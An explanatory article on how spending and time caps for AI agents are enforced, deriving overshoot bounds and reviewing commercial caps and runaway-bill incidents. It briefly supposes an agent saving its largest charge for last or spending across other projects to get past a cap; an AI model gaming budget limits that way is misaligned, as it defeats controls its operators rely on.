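# Checking limits before or after an action: how far AI systems can overshoot a cap

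## What do check-before and charge-after mean?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, calling tools and other models along the way. The people who run agents usually limit the total amount these steps can use. The limit is often in dollars or in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write and that providers bill for. Laws on AI measure the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Whatever the unit, software or a regulator has to compare a total with the limit at some point. This can happen before an action starts, when the amount it will use may still be unknown, or after it ends, when the amount is known but has already been used.

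### One call under three rules

Suppose an agent has a cap of $10.00 and has already spent $9.90. Its next model call may cost up to $2.00. The $10.00 is the *limit*, or cap, which is the total money, tokens, compute or impact that the system should not exceed. The call's *charge* is the amount it adds to the total. The $9.90 is the *tally*, the recorded sum of charges so far.

Under the simplest rule, the software compares the tally with the cap, finds that $9.90 is below $10.00, and lets the call run. If the call costs $1.40, the software adds this to the tally, bringing it to $11.30, and refuses the next call. The *overshoot*, the amount by which the true total ends up above the limit, is $1.30. While the call is running, it is an *in-flight action*, meaning that it has started but its charge is not yet in the tally. A second call that starts in the meantime is checked against the same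 $9.90 tally and also runs. The *reporting lag* is the delay between incurring a charge and its appearance in the tally. It can outlast the call if the provider reports usage late.

Another rule is to reserve the $2.00 first. A *reservation* is an amount held before an action starts so that no other action can use it. Here the reservation fails because $9.90 plus $2.00 is $11.90, which is over the cap, so the call never starts. If the agent had spent only $5.00, the reservation would have succeeded. After the call, the software would have replaced the $2.00 with the actual cost of $1.40 and returned the other $0.60 to the budget. This step is called *settlement*.

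The last rule is a *penalty*. It allows everything but subtracts points from the agent's score for each unit of something unwanted, in this case each dollar above the cap. Neither the points subtracted nor the spending has a fixed maximum. Suppose the agent earns 5 points for the work the call does and loses 2 points for every dollar above the cap. If the call costs $1.40 and takes spending $1.30 over the cap, the agent loses 2.60 points but still gains 2.40 overall, so an agent that maximises its score makes the call. At 4 points a dollar it would lose 5.20 points and do better to stop, provided it can foresee the cost.

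The result depends on what the call turns out to cost:

| True cost of the call | Compare the tally, then run | Reserve $2.00 first | Penalty of 2 points per dollar over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | Total $9.95 | Refused; total $9.90 | Total $9.95, no points lost |
| $1.40 | Total $11.30 | Refused; total $9.90 | Total $11.30, 2.60 points lost |
| $2.00 | Total $11.90 | Refused; total $9.90 | Total $11.90, 3.80 points lost |

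The top row shows the drawback of reserving, which is that the software refuses a five-cent call that would have fit under the cap. The benefit is that the total stays under the cap in every row. This is a *worst-case guarantee*, a bound that holds in every run, whatever the agent does, if the stated assumptions are true. Here the assumption is that the call cannot cost more than $2.00.

### A check before the call can still be charge-after

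A system is *check-before* only if no action can start unless an upper bound on its own charge fits within what is left of the limit. A system is *charge-after* if it records an action's charge once that charge has come in, so that only later actions can fail because of it. The two names are easy to confuse because many systems compare the tally of past charges with the cap before every action. These systems are still charge-after for the action that crosses the cap, because the check doesn't include that action's own charge.

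Pydantic's *Spend* is the manual page for a budget tool for agents. The tool reads its counters before every model request, but it "does not keep spend under the ceiling", because the request that crosses the ceiling still completes. Anthropic's *Session budgets* and Cloudflare's *Spend limits* describe the same order of events.

Research systems have the same gap. In *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026), some limits apply only after an agent returns, so the call that just finished can exceed them. The excess stays in the totals, and later work stops. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, note that the "hard" monitor in an earlier framework, Agent Contracts, runs between actions, so a single call can pass the budget before its usage is available. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested several cost-control tools on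 a runaway retry loop. Those that count dollars after each call let one overshooting call through and refused the next. Some designers include this overshoot in what they mean by a cap. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which sets out requirements for the software that runs an agent's loop, asks that a capped run stop "at or just after its cap".

Time limits can have the same gap. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a time limit that its own developers had declared in all 69 of their agent loops. The software checked that the limit was valid when each loop loaded and displayed it to the user before each run, but compared it with the elapsed time only at the start of each attempt. One loop with a 120-second limit ran a single attempt for more than 300 seconds, until an unrelated default setting ended it. Such a check, in the paper's words, "bounds the gap between attempts, not an attempt".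 The fix was to calculate the time remaining just before each attempt and cut the attempt off when that time runs out.

Checking the coming charge before each call is necessary, but calls that run at the same time can still exceed the cap together. Suppose the agent in the example has spent $5.00 and starts three calls at once, each of which may cost up to $2.00. Each call fits on its own, bringing the total to at most $7.00, but together they could bring it to $11.00. For this reason, Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, distinguishes two mechanisms. A "preflight" check rejects an operation that cannot fit but sets nothing aside for one that can, whereas a reservation records the operation's maximum charge before it begins. All three calls could pass a preflight check, but if each had to reserve $2.00 first, the third would have to wait or fail.

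Telephone companies dealt with this problem long before developers of AI agents did. *Diameter Credit-Control Application* (Bertz, Dolson and Lifshitz, 2019), the internet standard for charging prepaid phone and data services, defines credit control as checking that credit is available, reserving it, deducting the cost when the service is complete, and refunding what the customer did not use. The standard also allows a balance check on its own, with a warning that this does not guarantee that any credit will be left when the debit arrives.

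Syed and Silaghi (2026), in *Pollard*, a system for controlling and replaying agent runs, write the full rule as a single inequality. Let *B* be the settled spending, *e*<sub>j</sub> the amount reserved for each action *j* already in flight, *e*<sub>i</sub> the estimate for the new action, and *L* the limit. The new action may start only if

$$B + \sum_{j} e_j + e_i \le L .$$

In the opening example, the inequality is false because 9.90 + 0 + 2.00 is greater than 10.00. The charge-after rule compares only *B* and *L*. A preflight check adds *e*<sub>i</sub> but leaves out the sum over actions in flight. The database in Pollard makes the comparison and records the reservation in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two workers could both pass the check before either had reserved anything. On settlement, the database removes *e*<sub>i</sub> and adds the measured charge to *B*. If the charge is larger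 than the estimate, the excess still counts toward the total, so spending can exceed the limit when estimates are too low.

In an experiment in *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026), a task needed a reservation of $0.039834 against an allowance of $0.025, so the software denied it and made no model call. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across cloud and local machines, gives an example of settlement in which it reserved $0.05 for a job, charged the $0.0321 that the agent reported, and released the reservation at the end. Sometimes no reliable charge comes back. Zhang's system, which budgets resources such as tokens, calls and processor time rather than money, then releases the reservation if the action certainly never started. Otherwise, it charges the full reserved amount if it has no better measurement.

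### Why the cost is often unknown until the end

The main reason to charge after an action is that the exact charge is often unknown beforehand. If it were known, a system could enforce a cap by subtracting each charge from the remaining budget before acting. But a language model writes its answer one token at a time until it stops, so the length of the input is known before the call and the length of the output is not. With an agent, the number of calls is also unknown. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *BAGEN* that developers today mostly measure an agent's cost only after the run.

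In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 programming problems, four times each. Token use on the same problem varied by up to thirtyfold between runs, though the gap between the most expensive and cheapest runs was more typically about twofold. The models also predicted their own usage before starting. These predictions correlated only weakly to moderately with actual usage (0.39 at best) and were systematically too low, so a ceiling based on them would tend to be exceeded.

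*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a smaller spread in token use, only 1.34-fold, when an agent repeats an identical task description, and says that predicting the distribution of costs takes little compute. This result may be closer to that of Bai and colleagues than it looks, since their thirtyfold spread was the extreme and their average was twofold. A good forecast helps a user plan, but check-before needs a number that the action cannot exceed. The ranges that agents predict for themselves do not supply one. Even after dedicated training, the ranges in the tests by Lin and colleagues contained the true remaining cost at most 47 percent of the time.

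One way to get a maximum is to cap the length of the model's output, which providers let customers do. *MeterRouter* (2026), a method for choosing which model handles each step of a task, converts the money left into such a cap before every call. In the opening example, ten cents would buy 5,000 output tokens at an illustrative price of $20 per million, ignoring the cost of the input. The call could then go ahead with a shorter output, but the answer might break off in the middle.

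Reserving the maximum can be wasteful when it is far above typical use. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (2026) considers a provider that must decide which jobs to accept. Pricing every job at its worst case can leave much of the capacity idle when a few outputs are very long, but relying on expected use alone can exceed the capacity in rare cases. The paper proposes planning with average use and committing capacity based on the maximum.

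The amount of computation is easier to forecast for a training run than for an agent run, because the developer chooses the model's size and the amount of data. Restarts and extensions can still change the final amount.

Side effects are the hardest case because there is no standard amount to charge for them. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) proposes a ledger for agents' irreversible actions, in which each action has a declared charge for the loss it may cause. The ledger can enforce only the declared charges. When the experimenters set the charges at half their proper level, 32 percent of runs overdrew the budget with no sign of trouble. When they set them at four times that level, the agents carried out only 5 percent of the proposed work by value. The paper recommends erring on the high side because the problems caused by excessive charges are at least visible. A reservation system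 may therefore look strictly check-before and still let the true total exceed the limit if the maximum it reserves for an action is too low.

### Where the four settings stand

Most spend caps on AI agents check the running total against the cap before each request but add the request's charge afterwards, so they are charge-after for the request that exceeds the cap. Rate limits on an API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model, can be check-before or charge-after. Some providers count a request at its maximum length when it arrives, and others count the tokens the model actually produces. A developer that crosses a compute threshold in AI law can generally continue training but takes on legal duties, so these thresholds are generally not caps. Impact penalties are used in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent with numerical rewards. They lower the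 reward for each unit of side effect without forbidding any action.

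## How far past a limit can a system go?

How far a system overshoots depends on how much spending is missing from the tally when the last action starts. Let *B* now be the limit (in Pollard's inequality it was the settled spending) and *c* the largest charge a single action can produce. In the opening example, *B* is $10 and *c* is $2.

### The worst case under charge-after

Suppose an agent runs one action at a time, each action adds at most *c* to a tally, and the software starts an action whenever the tally is below *B*. When the last action starts, the tally includes every earlier action and is still below *B*, so the final total is below *B* + *c*. No smaller bound holds in every run. With a $10 cap and calls that cost up to $2, an agent that has spent $9.99 may still start a $2 call and finish at $11.99. If spending is tracked in units smaller than a cent, the total can get arbitrarily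 close to $12.

The possible overshoot in dollars depends on the cost of the most expensive action, *c*, but not on the limit, *B*. A $2 call can exceed a $10 limit by almost 20 percent, but a $1,000 limit by only about 0.2 percent. Charging after each action therefore does little harm when *B* is much larger than *c*.

If up to *n* actions can run at once, the tally is below *B* when the last one starts, but it may not yet include the charges for that action and the *n* − 1 already running. These charges add at most *nc*, so the total ends below *B* + *nc*. An agent can come close to this bound by bringing the tally almost to *B* and then starting *n* actions together that each add about *c*.

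In Anthropic's session budgets, all the threads of a session share one cap, and the session can overshoot it by at most one model request per thread. Anthropic gives the example of a session with a 50-cent cap that pauses at 53 cents, but a single request can cost far more than three cents. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a study of how developers use coding agents, lists recent Claude Opus models at $5 per million fresh input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those prices, a request with a million fresh input tokens and 32,000 output tokens costs $5.80.

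A reporting lag makes matters worse. Suppose a charge can take up to a time *t* to reach the tally after its action ends, and finished actions can add at most *r* dollars per minute. When the last action starts, the tally may also lack everything that finished during the previous *t* minutes, which is at most *rt*. The total then ends below

$$B + nc + rt .$$

With a $10 limit, three $2 calls running at once, a ten-minute reporting lag and spending of up to $3 a minute, the system can spend at most $10 + $6 + $30 = $46. Most of the excess comes from the lag, so faster reporting would help more than cheaper calls.

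If there is no largest charge, there is no bound on how far a single action can overshoot the cap, even if every action's charge is finite. The usual remedy is to create a maximum by limiting each action's output or running time. Checking more often also helps, because *c* is really the most an agent can spend between checks.

### The average overshoot

Most runs end well short of the worst case. To estimate a typical overshoot, suppose that the charges are independent random draws from one distribution, and write *X* for a single charge. Renewal theory, the branch of probability that deals with sums of this kind, gives the mean overshoot when the limit is large:

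$$\frac{E[X^2]}{2\,E[X]}$$

Here *E*[*X*] is the mean charge and *E*[*X*²] is the mean of the squared charge. The formula comes from picturing the charges laid end to end along a line, each as long as its amount, with the limit as a point somewhere on that line. A long charge covers more of the line than a short one, so the limit is more likely to fall inside it. Weighting each charge by its length gives the charge that crosses the limit a mean of *E*[*X*²]/*E*[*X*], which is larger than the ordinary mean. The limit is equally likely to fall anywhere within that charge, so on average half of the charge lies beyond it.

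Statisticians call this effect size bias. *Size bias for one and all* (Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman, 2013) introduces it with the problem of waiting for a bus. Someone who reaches the stop at an arbitrary moment is more likely to arrive during a long gap between buses than a short one, so their average wait is longer than half the average gap.

Suppose an agent's calls cost 1 cent 99 percent of the time and $1 the other 1 percent. In cents, the mean charge is 0.99 + 1.00 = 1.99, and the mean squared charge is 0.99 + 100 = 100.99. The formula gives a mean overshoot of about 25 cents, almost 13 times the mean charge. The largest possible overshoot is just under $1.

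The rare dollar calls account for nearly all of that average. In a typical batch of 100 calls, the 99 cheap ones cost 99 cents in total and the expensive one costs 100 cents, so the limit falls inside a dollar call about half the time. The overshoot in those cases averages about 50 cents, which adds about 25 cents to the overall average. Splitting the dollar calls into smaller ones would reduce the overshoot, but making the cheap calls cheaper would not.

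*On Lorden's Inequality and Renewal-Type Processes with Dependent Inter-renewal Times* (Kalimulina and Zverkina, 2025) gives the conditions for the formula. The charges must not all be multiples of one unit, and the mean squared charge, *E*[*X*²], must be finite. Charges in whole cents break the first condition, but in this example that changes the answer by only half a cent. Breaking the second matters much more, because the average overshoot then grows without bound as the limit rises. This can happen even when the mean charge is finite, if extreme charges are frequent enough to make *E*[*X*²] infinite.

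### Lorden's inequality

The formula describes large limits, and a smaller limit can have a higher mean overshoot. With a limit of 70 cents, the agent in the example overshoots by 30.5 cents on average. A bound that covers every limit comes from Lorden (1970), in *On Excess Over the Boundary*:

$$E[\text{overshoot}] \le \frac{E[X^2]}{E[X]}$$

This bound is twice the long-run value, or about 51 cents in the example. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a survey of Lorden's work, compares it with an earlier bound by the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald's bound can be much too high when there are large gaps between the possible charges. The example has such a gap, between 1 cent and $1, and Wald's bound is 99 cents.

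When no charge is negative, a short proof is possible using ideas that Bartroff and Tartakovsky highlight in Lorden's own. Let *R*(*b*) be the overshoot at limit *b*, *m*(*b*) its mean, and *N*(*b*) the number of actions needed to pass *b*. Mean spending equals the mean number of actions times the mean charge, a result known as Wald's equation:

$$b + m(b) = E[N(b)]\,E[X]$$

Choose any *a* between 0 and *b*. An agent that passes *a* and then spends more than a further *b* − *a* has certainly passed *b*. The mean of *N*(*b*) is therefore at most the mean of *N*(*a*) plus the mean of *N*(*b* − *a*). Wald's equation turns this into a statement about overshoots, *m*(*b*) ≤ *m*(*a*) + *m*(*b* − *a*). Adding this up over every *a* from 0 to *b* gives

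$$b\,m(b) \le 2\int_0^b m(a)\,da .$$

The integral is an area. In a single run, as the limit rises through a charge of size *x*, the overshoot falls steadily from *x* to 0 and traces a triangle of area *x*²/2. Adding the triangles for all *N*(*b*) charges and removing the part beyond *b*, which has area *R*(*b*)²/2, gives on average

$$2\int_0^b m(a)\,da = E[N(b)]\,E[X^2] - E[R(b)^2] .$$

Wald's equation lets us replace *E*[*N*(*b*)] with (*b* + *m*(*b*))/*E*[*X*]. The mean of a square is also never less than the square of the mean, so *E*[*R*(*b*)²] is at least *m*(*b*)². Combining these with the previous inequality gives

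$$\bigl(b + m(b)\bigr)\,m(b) \le \bigl(b + m(b)\bigr)\,\frac{E[X^2]}{E[X]} ,$$

and dividing both sides by *b* + *m*(*b*) leaves Lorden's inequality. His theorem also allows negative charges, such as refunds, provided the mean charge is positive. The numerator then counts only the positive charges.

For large limits, Lorden's bound on the mean overshoot is usually about twice as large as it needs to be. Kalimulina and Kelbert (2026) show in *Uniform Lorden-type bounds for overshoot moments for standard exponential families* that, for one class of distributions, the mean overshoot is at most half of Lorden's bound plus a correction that shrinks exponentially as the limit grows.

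### What real charges look like

Coding agents run up uneven charges, which make overshoots large. Zhu and colleagues collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex. A step, meaning one model call and the tool calls it leads to, cost 11 cents on average, with a median of 7 cents and a 99th percentile of 72 cents. The cost of whole sessions varied far more, with a mean of $9.70, a median of 61 cents, and a 99th percentile of $178.

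If software checks a large cap only between sessions, these figures imply an average overshoot of at least $16, even though half of all sessions cost 61 cents or less. Since 1 percent of sessions cost at least $178, the mean squared cost is at least 0.01 × 178², or about 317, and dividing that by twice the mean cost gives the $16. If the software checks between steps instead, the typical charge between checks is much smaller.

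Some steps are expensive because the provider has deleted its temporary copy of the processed conversation. Providers charge about a tenth of the normal input price to reread this copy, but they may delete it if the user pauses for too long. The whole history is then billed at full price in the next step. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, newly processed input cost less than a cent in the median step and 68 cents at the 99th percentile.

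Successive steps are not independent, either. The conversation grew at more than 96 percent of steps, and the model rereads it at each step, so later steps tend to cost more. An agent usually reaches its cap late in a session, so a formula that uses the average over all steps can underestimate the overshoot. Bai and colleagues also found that the most expensive problems had the largest differences in cost between runs. Lorden extended the inequality to some dependent charges, but only if the mean squared charge at each step is at most a fixed multiple of the mean charge at that step.

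The worst-case bound of *B* + *c* needs none of these assumptions. It is also safer to use when an agent can choose its charges, because the agent might save its largest charge for last.

### Reserving first keeps the total within the limit

Check-before prevents any overshoot if every reservation is at least as large as the actual charge and the software never lets settled spending plus outstanding reservations exceed *B*.

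This holds because that sum starts at zero and rises only when the software grants a reservation, which it does only if the new sum is within *B*. Settlement replaces a reservation with a charge that is no larger, so it cannot raise the sum. The sum therefore never exceeds *B*. No unsettled action costs more than its reservation, so true spending never exceeds the sum and also stays within *B*.

The proof doesn't depend on how many actions run at once or in what order they finish. A late report delays settlement, which ties up the reserved money for longer, but it doesn't cause an overshoot.

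If reservations can be too low, the guarantee weakens gradually. Suppose each reservation can fall short by up to *d*, and up to *n* actions can be unsettled at a time. When the last action starts, settled spending plus reservations is at most *B*. Each unsettled action can then exceed its reservation by at most *d*, so the total is at most *B* + *nd*. If the system reserves nothing, *d* equals *c* and the bound is *B* + *nc*, the same as when it charges after each action.

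This guarantee can leave part of the budget unused. If an agent runs one action at a time, the software refuses an action only when the remaining budget is smaller than the action's reservation, so a refusal leaves less than one reservation unspent. With $2 reservations and a $10 limit, an agent that has spent $8.01 must stop with $1.99 left.

For a single agent that always reserves *c*, this is the same as charge-after with the limit lowered by *c*, except when the tally exactly equals the lowered limit. The same theory therefore gives the average amount left unspent. If every call in the one-cent-or-a-dollar example must reserve $1, the agent stops with about 74 cents unspent on average, whereas charge-after would overspend by about 25 cents. Neither amount matters much under a $1,000 limit, but 74 cents is over a third of a $2 limit.

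Reservations also tie up money while actions run. If $10 remains and each call costs 40 cents but must reserve $2, only five calls can run at once, although the money would cover 25. In practice, the default estimator in Khan's budget tool reserves four to six times the actual cost. Counting tokens more exactly brings the reservation close to the actual cost but adds roughly 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

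### Why a check without a reservation fails

A preflight check, which reserves none of the budget, is enough when actions run one at a time. When *n* actions start at once, each action's check leaves out the other *n* − 1, which can add up to (*n* − 1)*c*, so the total can reach *B* + (*n* − 1)*c*. For example, if an agent has spent $8 of its $10 budget and starts three $2 calls together, each call passes the check and the total comes to $14.

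| Rule, with a $10 limit and calls of up to $2 | One call at a time | Three calls at once |
|---|---|---|
| Charge-after | Just under $12 | Just under $16 |
| Preflight check, no reservation | $10 | $14 |
| Reservation | $10 | $10 |

These figures assume that every charge is added to the tally correctly. Simultaneous actions can also cause charges to go missing, an error database engineers call a lost update. If three workers each read a tally of $0, spend $2, and write back $2, the tally shows $2 when the true total is $6. If this happens every time, the tally reaches $10 after five rounds, but the workers have spent $30. Unlike the other overshoots so far, this error grows with the limit. In Khan's tests, agents sharing an unprotected counter overshot in all 30 runs, while a properly locked counter prevented the overshoot.

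*Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) examines when computers can safely update shared data without coordinating. Bank withdrawals are a standard example of updates that do need coordination, because simultaneous withdrawals can overdraw an account. A shared spending limit has the same structure, so workers drawing on it need to coordinate or divide it among themselves in advance.

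The delay from coordination is often small compared with a model call. Bailis and colleagues put it at 83 milliseconds between Virginia and Oregon, while the median model call in the data from Zhu and colleagues took 4.9 seconds. More seriously, the same delay limits a single shared record to about 12 updates a second, which could slow a large group of agents drawing on one budget.

Another possible fix is to check again at the end. O'Neil (1986), in *The Escrow Transactional Method*, describes an earlier database feature that tested a quantity when a transaction requested it, without reserving it, and repeated the test just before making the change. If the second test failed, the database cancelled the transaction. Cancelling works for a stock record, which the database can leave unchanged, but not for a model call, which the provider has already run and charged for. O'Neil's method instead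 reserves the quantity at the first request, which guarantees that the update can go ahead at any later time, in any order relative to other guaranteed updates.

### Forgiving an overshoot or carrying it forward

Many limits apply to a period, such as a day or a month. When a new period begins, the software can either reset the tally to zero, which cancels any overshoot, or start the tally at the amount of the overshoot, which counts the excess against the new period's limit.

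If the software doesn't deduct an overshoot from the next period's limit, spending can reach almost *B* + *c* in every period, and so can the long-run average. With a $10 daily limit and $2 calls, an agent running one call at a time could spend almost $360 in 30 days instead of $300. Shorter periods increase the possible overspending. If 24 hourly limits of about 42 cents replaced the daily limit, the agent could overshoot by almost $2 every hour and spend almost $58 in a day.

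Debt prevents the excess from building up. Let *D*<sub>i</sub> be the debt at the end of period *i*, starting from zero. Spending in that period is at most *B* + *D*<sub>i</sub> − *D*<sub>i−1</sub>, because the agent must first cover the old debt and can exceed the limit only by taking on new debt. When we add this up over *k* periods, all the intermediate debts cancel:

$$\text{total spending} \le kB + D_k < kB + c$$

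The average per period is therefore below *B* + *c*/*k*, which approaches *B* as *k* grows. In the 30-day example, the total stays below $302. If *n* actions run at once, *nc* replaces *c*, but the average still approaches *B*. Even with debt, a single period can exceed the limit, since the agent can spend almost $12 on one day and make up for it the next.

Anthropic's session budgets carry an overshoot forward within a session but not from one session to the next. If a session pauses at 53 cents under a 50-cent cap and the user raises the cap to $1, the 53 cents still count and the session has 47 cents left. A deployment, which starts many sessions with the same settings, gives each new session the full cap regardless of what earlier sessions spent. Every session can therefore overshoot, and the cap doesn't limit the deployment's total spending.

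## What do spend caps on AI agents guarantee?

Most commercial spend caps count an action's cost after it runs, so total spending can approach *B* + *nc* + *rt*, where *B* is the cap, *nc* is the cost of the actions in flight, and *rt* is the amount spent during the reporting lag. In some products the overshoot is mostly *nc*, the price of a few model requests, while in others it is mostly *rt*, which is whatever an agent can spend in ten minutes or a day.

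### Caps that check between requests

Anthropic's session budgets have the tightest documented bound on overshoot. The platform prices each session continuously, so the lag is close to zero and only the *nc* term remains, with one request in flight per thread. In *Budgets*, a tutorial for Anthropic's customers, Avilla (2026) gave a research agent a 10-cent cap and asked it for a report on a software market. The session paused at 12 cents after 11 tool calls, before the agent had written anything. Avilla then raised the cap to $5, and the agent finished the report for a total of $1.83.

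If ten threads were each partway through a $5.80 request, like the one priced in the previous section, the session could end almost $58 over its cap.

Anthropic counts model tokens, web searches (at $10 per 1,000) and running time (at 8 cents an hour) toward the cap. It uses public list prices, so a customer with a discount reaches the cap before their actual bill reaches that amount. The count leaves out anything the agent buys through its tools, such as a server on the customer's cloud account. The cap also cannot reverse what the agent has already done. It stops new model requests, but a tool that is already running on the customer's side can still finish, and the paused session accepts its result.

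Avilla recommends using session budgets alongside limits for the whole organisation. With session budgets alone, a deployment that starts one session an hour, each capped at $20, can spend $480 a day without any session exceeding its cap.

LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes a similar cap in software that developers place between their agents and the model providers. LiteLLM also adds each call's cost to the total after the call, and in its sample error message, a session with a $5.00 cap stopped at $5.0032. But the recorded total expires after an hour by default. If the hour runs from the session's first call, an agent that works for 24 hours could spend $5 every hour, or $120 in total.

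LiteLLM can also cap the number of calls in a session. This cap can work without any overshoot because each call adds exactly one to the count, so the software can calculate the new total before the call starts. If a session can make 25 calls and each costs at most $2, it can't spend more than $50, even if the dollar tally is wrong. The count expires after an hour by default, so a longer session may need a longer expiry time.

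### Caps that a burst can exceed

In June 2026, Cloudflare added dollar limits to its AI Gateway, which passes customers' requests on to model providers (*Control AI costs with spend limits*, 2026). Cloudflare describes the limits as "eventually consistent", meaning that different parts of the system may briefly work from different tallies. It warns that a burst of simultaneous requests can exceed the limit before enforcement catches up.

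The main term is *nc*, the number of requests times the cost of each, and the spend limit doesn't restrict *n*. If an agent has nearly reached its limit and starts 200 requests that cost 50 cents each, it can overshoot by about $100. A separate limit on the number of requests would reduce the overshoot.

The total also depends on how the customer divides the budget. A Cloudflare rule can give every user or agent a separate allowance, so a limit of $200 a day per user allows 100 users to spend $20,000 a day. The customer can add a second rule for the whole gateway, such as $10,000 a day, and the gateway blocks a request if any budget that applies to it has run out. Customers can instead have the gateway switch to a cheaper model when the budget for the main one runs out. The limit then caps spending on the main model but not the total, because the agent keeps spending on the cheaper one. Cloudflare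 estimates spending from token counts and known prices, so its tally may differ from the provider's bill.

OpenAI's limits can also let extra requests through. *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which only send a notification, from hard limits, which make requests fail for the rest of the month. The limits can apply to one project or a whole organisation. OpenAI says it may process "a small amount of extra usage" while the change spreads through its systems. The relevant term is *rt*, but OpenAI doesn't give a value for the delay, *t*, so customers can't calculate a worst case.

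OpenAI's caps have also changed over time. In May 2024, Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, welcomed a new monthly cap for OpenAI projects. According to the settings page, OpenAI would reject requests once a project had exceeded the cap. A customer later reported in *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that spending had continued past the cap. The customer wrote that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed the documentation was wrong and project limits now only triggered notifications. OpenAI now offers hard limits again, according to its current documentation, but customers have to turn enforcement on.

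### Caps that lag by minutes or hours

Google is more specific about the delay. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) introduced monthly spend caps for projects in AI Studio, Google's website for developers who use its Gemini models. The caps have a delay of about ten minutes, and the customer pays for any excess in that time. An agent that spends $3 a minute could exceed its cap by about $30 (*rt*), and one that spends $300 a minute by about $3,000.

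Google has since brought similar caps to its wider cloud platform. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) lists four services they cover: the Gemini API, a platform for building agents, and two services that run customers' programs. Actual costs can take more than a day to appear in Google's billing reports. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that the company estimates costs from list prices where it can, so that it can act sooner. For services without a fast estimate, the cap depends on the slower billing data.

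Google advises customers to set the cap slightly below the most they are willing to spend, and the general bound can be used to work out how far below. A customer who can't afford more than $500 and whose agents spend at most $3 a minute should set the cap below $470, which leaves $30 for a ten-minute lag and the rest for the cost of any requests in flight.

This calculation assumes that spending stops when the cap takes effect. Google's caps block new requests to the chosen service, but storage and computing resources already running keep adding charges. Renting a server, for example, has no maximum charge, because the server costs money until someone shuts it down. Each cap also covers only one service in one project, so an agent with access to several projects could keep spending in the others.

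A blocked service starts again automatically on the first day of the next month, with the tally at zero. An agent still retrying the same failed task can then spend a second month's budget. If the customer lifts the cap by hand, no cap applies for the rest of the month unless they also set a higher amount.

The longest delays are at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS updates its budgets up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, according to its *Managing your costs with AWS Budgets*. An agent spending $3 a minute would spend $1,440 in eight hours. The billing data can itself be up to 24 hours old, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), and in 24 hours the agent would spend $4,320. Customers can have a budget send an alert or apply a rule, such as one that stops an account from creating new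 resources. That rule leaves existing servers running, so the cost can keep rising after it takes effect.

### A cap on the bill

In September 2026 AWS announced a different kind of limit, so far available to only some customers. AWS's *Create a spend limit in AWS Settings* describes it as "the most you'll pay per month for a project", before tax. When a project reaches the limit, AWS pauses it and stops its resources, including servers.

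The AWS spending limit appears to cap the customer's bill rather than their usage. To restart a paused project, the customer must set a new limit that covers the month's spending so far plus "any usage that was not charged". That wording suggests that AWS doesn't bill for usage above the limit while the project stays paused. If so, the overshoot still happens, but AWS pays for it. This would protect the customer's money as well as a true cap, but it wouldn't limit how much computing an agent uses or what the agent does with it.

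AWS also refuses to register a web domain if the price doesn't fit within the limit. It can check before the purchase because a domain has a fixed price. Customers with a spend limit can buy only one domain every 24 hours, perhaps to give each purchase time to be added to the total.

With optional controls, AWS can block new resources about seven days before it expects a project to reach its limit, pause idle resources at five days, and stop the most expensive ones at four. AWS suggests the last control might help with a sudden spike, but these forecasts seem better suited to gradual growth than to an agent that uses a month's budget in an hour.

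Stopping a project can also do damage. If the project's most expensive resource is reserved capacity for a model the customer has trained further, AWS deletes both the capacity and the model's weights. It also deletes a paused project's data if the customer does nothing for 90 days. AWS sets a minimum limit of $20, or more if the project is likely to spend more, so that normal variation in use is unlikely to trigger a pause.

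### Missing caps and late caps

A developer at a small Mexican software firm that normally spent $180 a month reported on Reddit that its Gemini account had run up $82,314.44 in 48 hours, apparently because someone had stolen its API key. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* lists request quotas and spending alerts as the controls available to developers. Neither caps spending in dollars, so this case involved no cap rather than one that took effect too late.

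The charges averaged $28.58 a minute, so a cap with AI Studio's ten-minute lag would have let through about $286 beyond the limit. With a monthly cap of $200, the firm would have owed about $486, less than 1 percent of the actual bill. The overshoot would still have been larger than the cap, because the thief spent $200 every seven minutes on average. These figures assume a steady rate. If all the spending took place in 12 of the 48 hours, the rate was four times as high, and the overshoot would have been about $1,143.

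Another bill, which did not involve theft, grew much faster. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant, based on coverage by Help Net Security. A financial company's agent was checking its accounts for errors when it reached a corrupted record and its formatting tool failed. The agent kept trying to correct the problem, making more than 15,000 calls in under an hour and running up a bill of about $50,000.

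Churchill attributes the loss to a missing ceiling. A ceiling that lagged ten minutes behind spending would still have allowed an overshoot of more than $8,300, because the agent spent more than $830 a minute. The agent made more than four calls a second, at an average of about $3.33 each. If each call took five seconds, about 21 would have been in flight at a time, so a cap that updated after every call would have overshot by around $70. The agent could also write to the company's live billing databases, and it disrupted real transactions, which no spend cap could have undone.

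Customers usually have to ask for a cap. An Anthropic session, for example, has none unless the customer sets one when creating it. Willison (2026) argues in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that hard caps should be the default, with a clearly marked option to remove them. One objection is that businesses don't want their services to fail when they go over budget. Willison expects most would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000.

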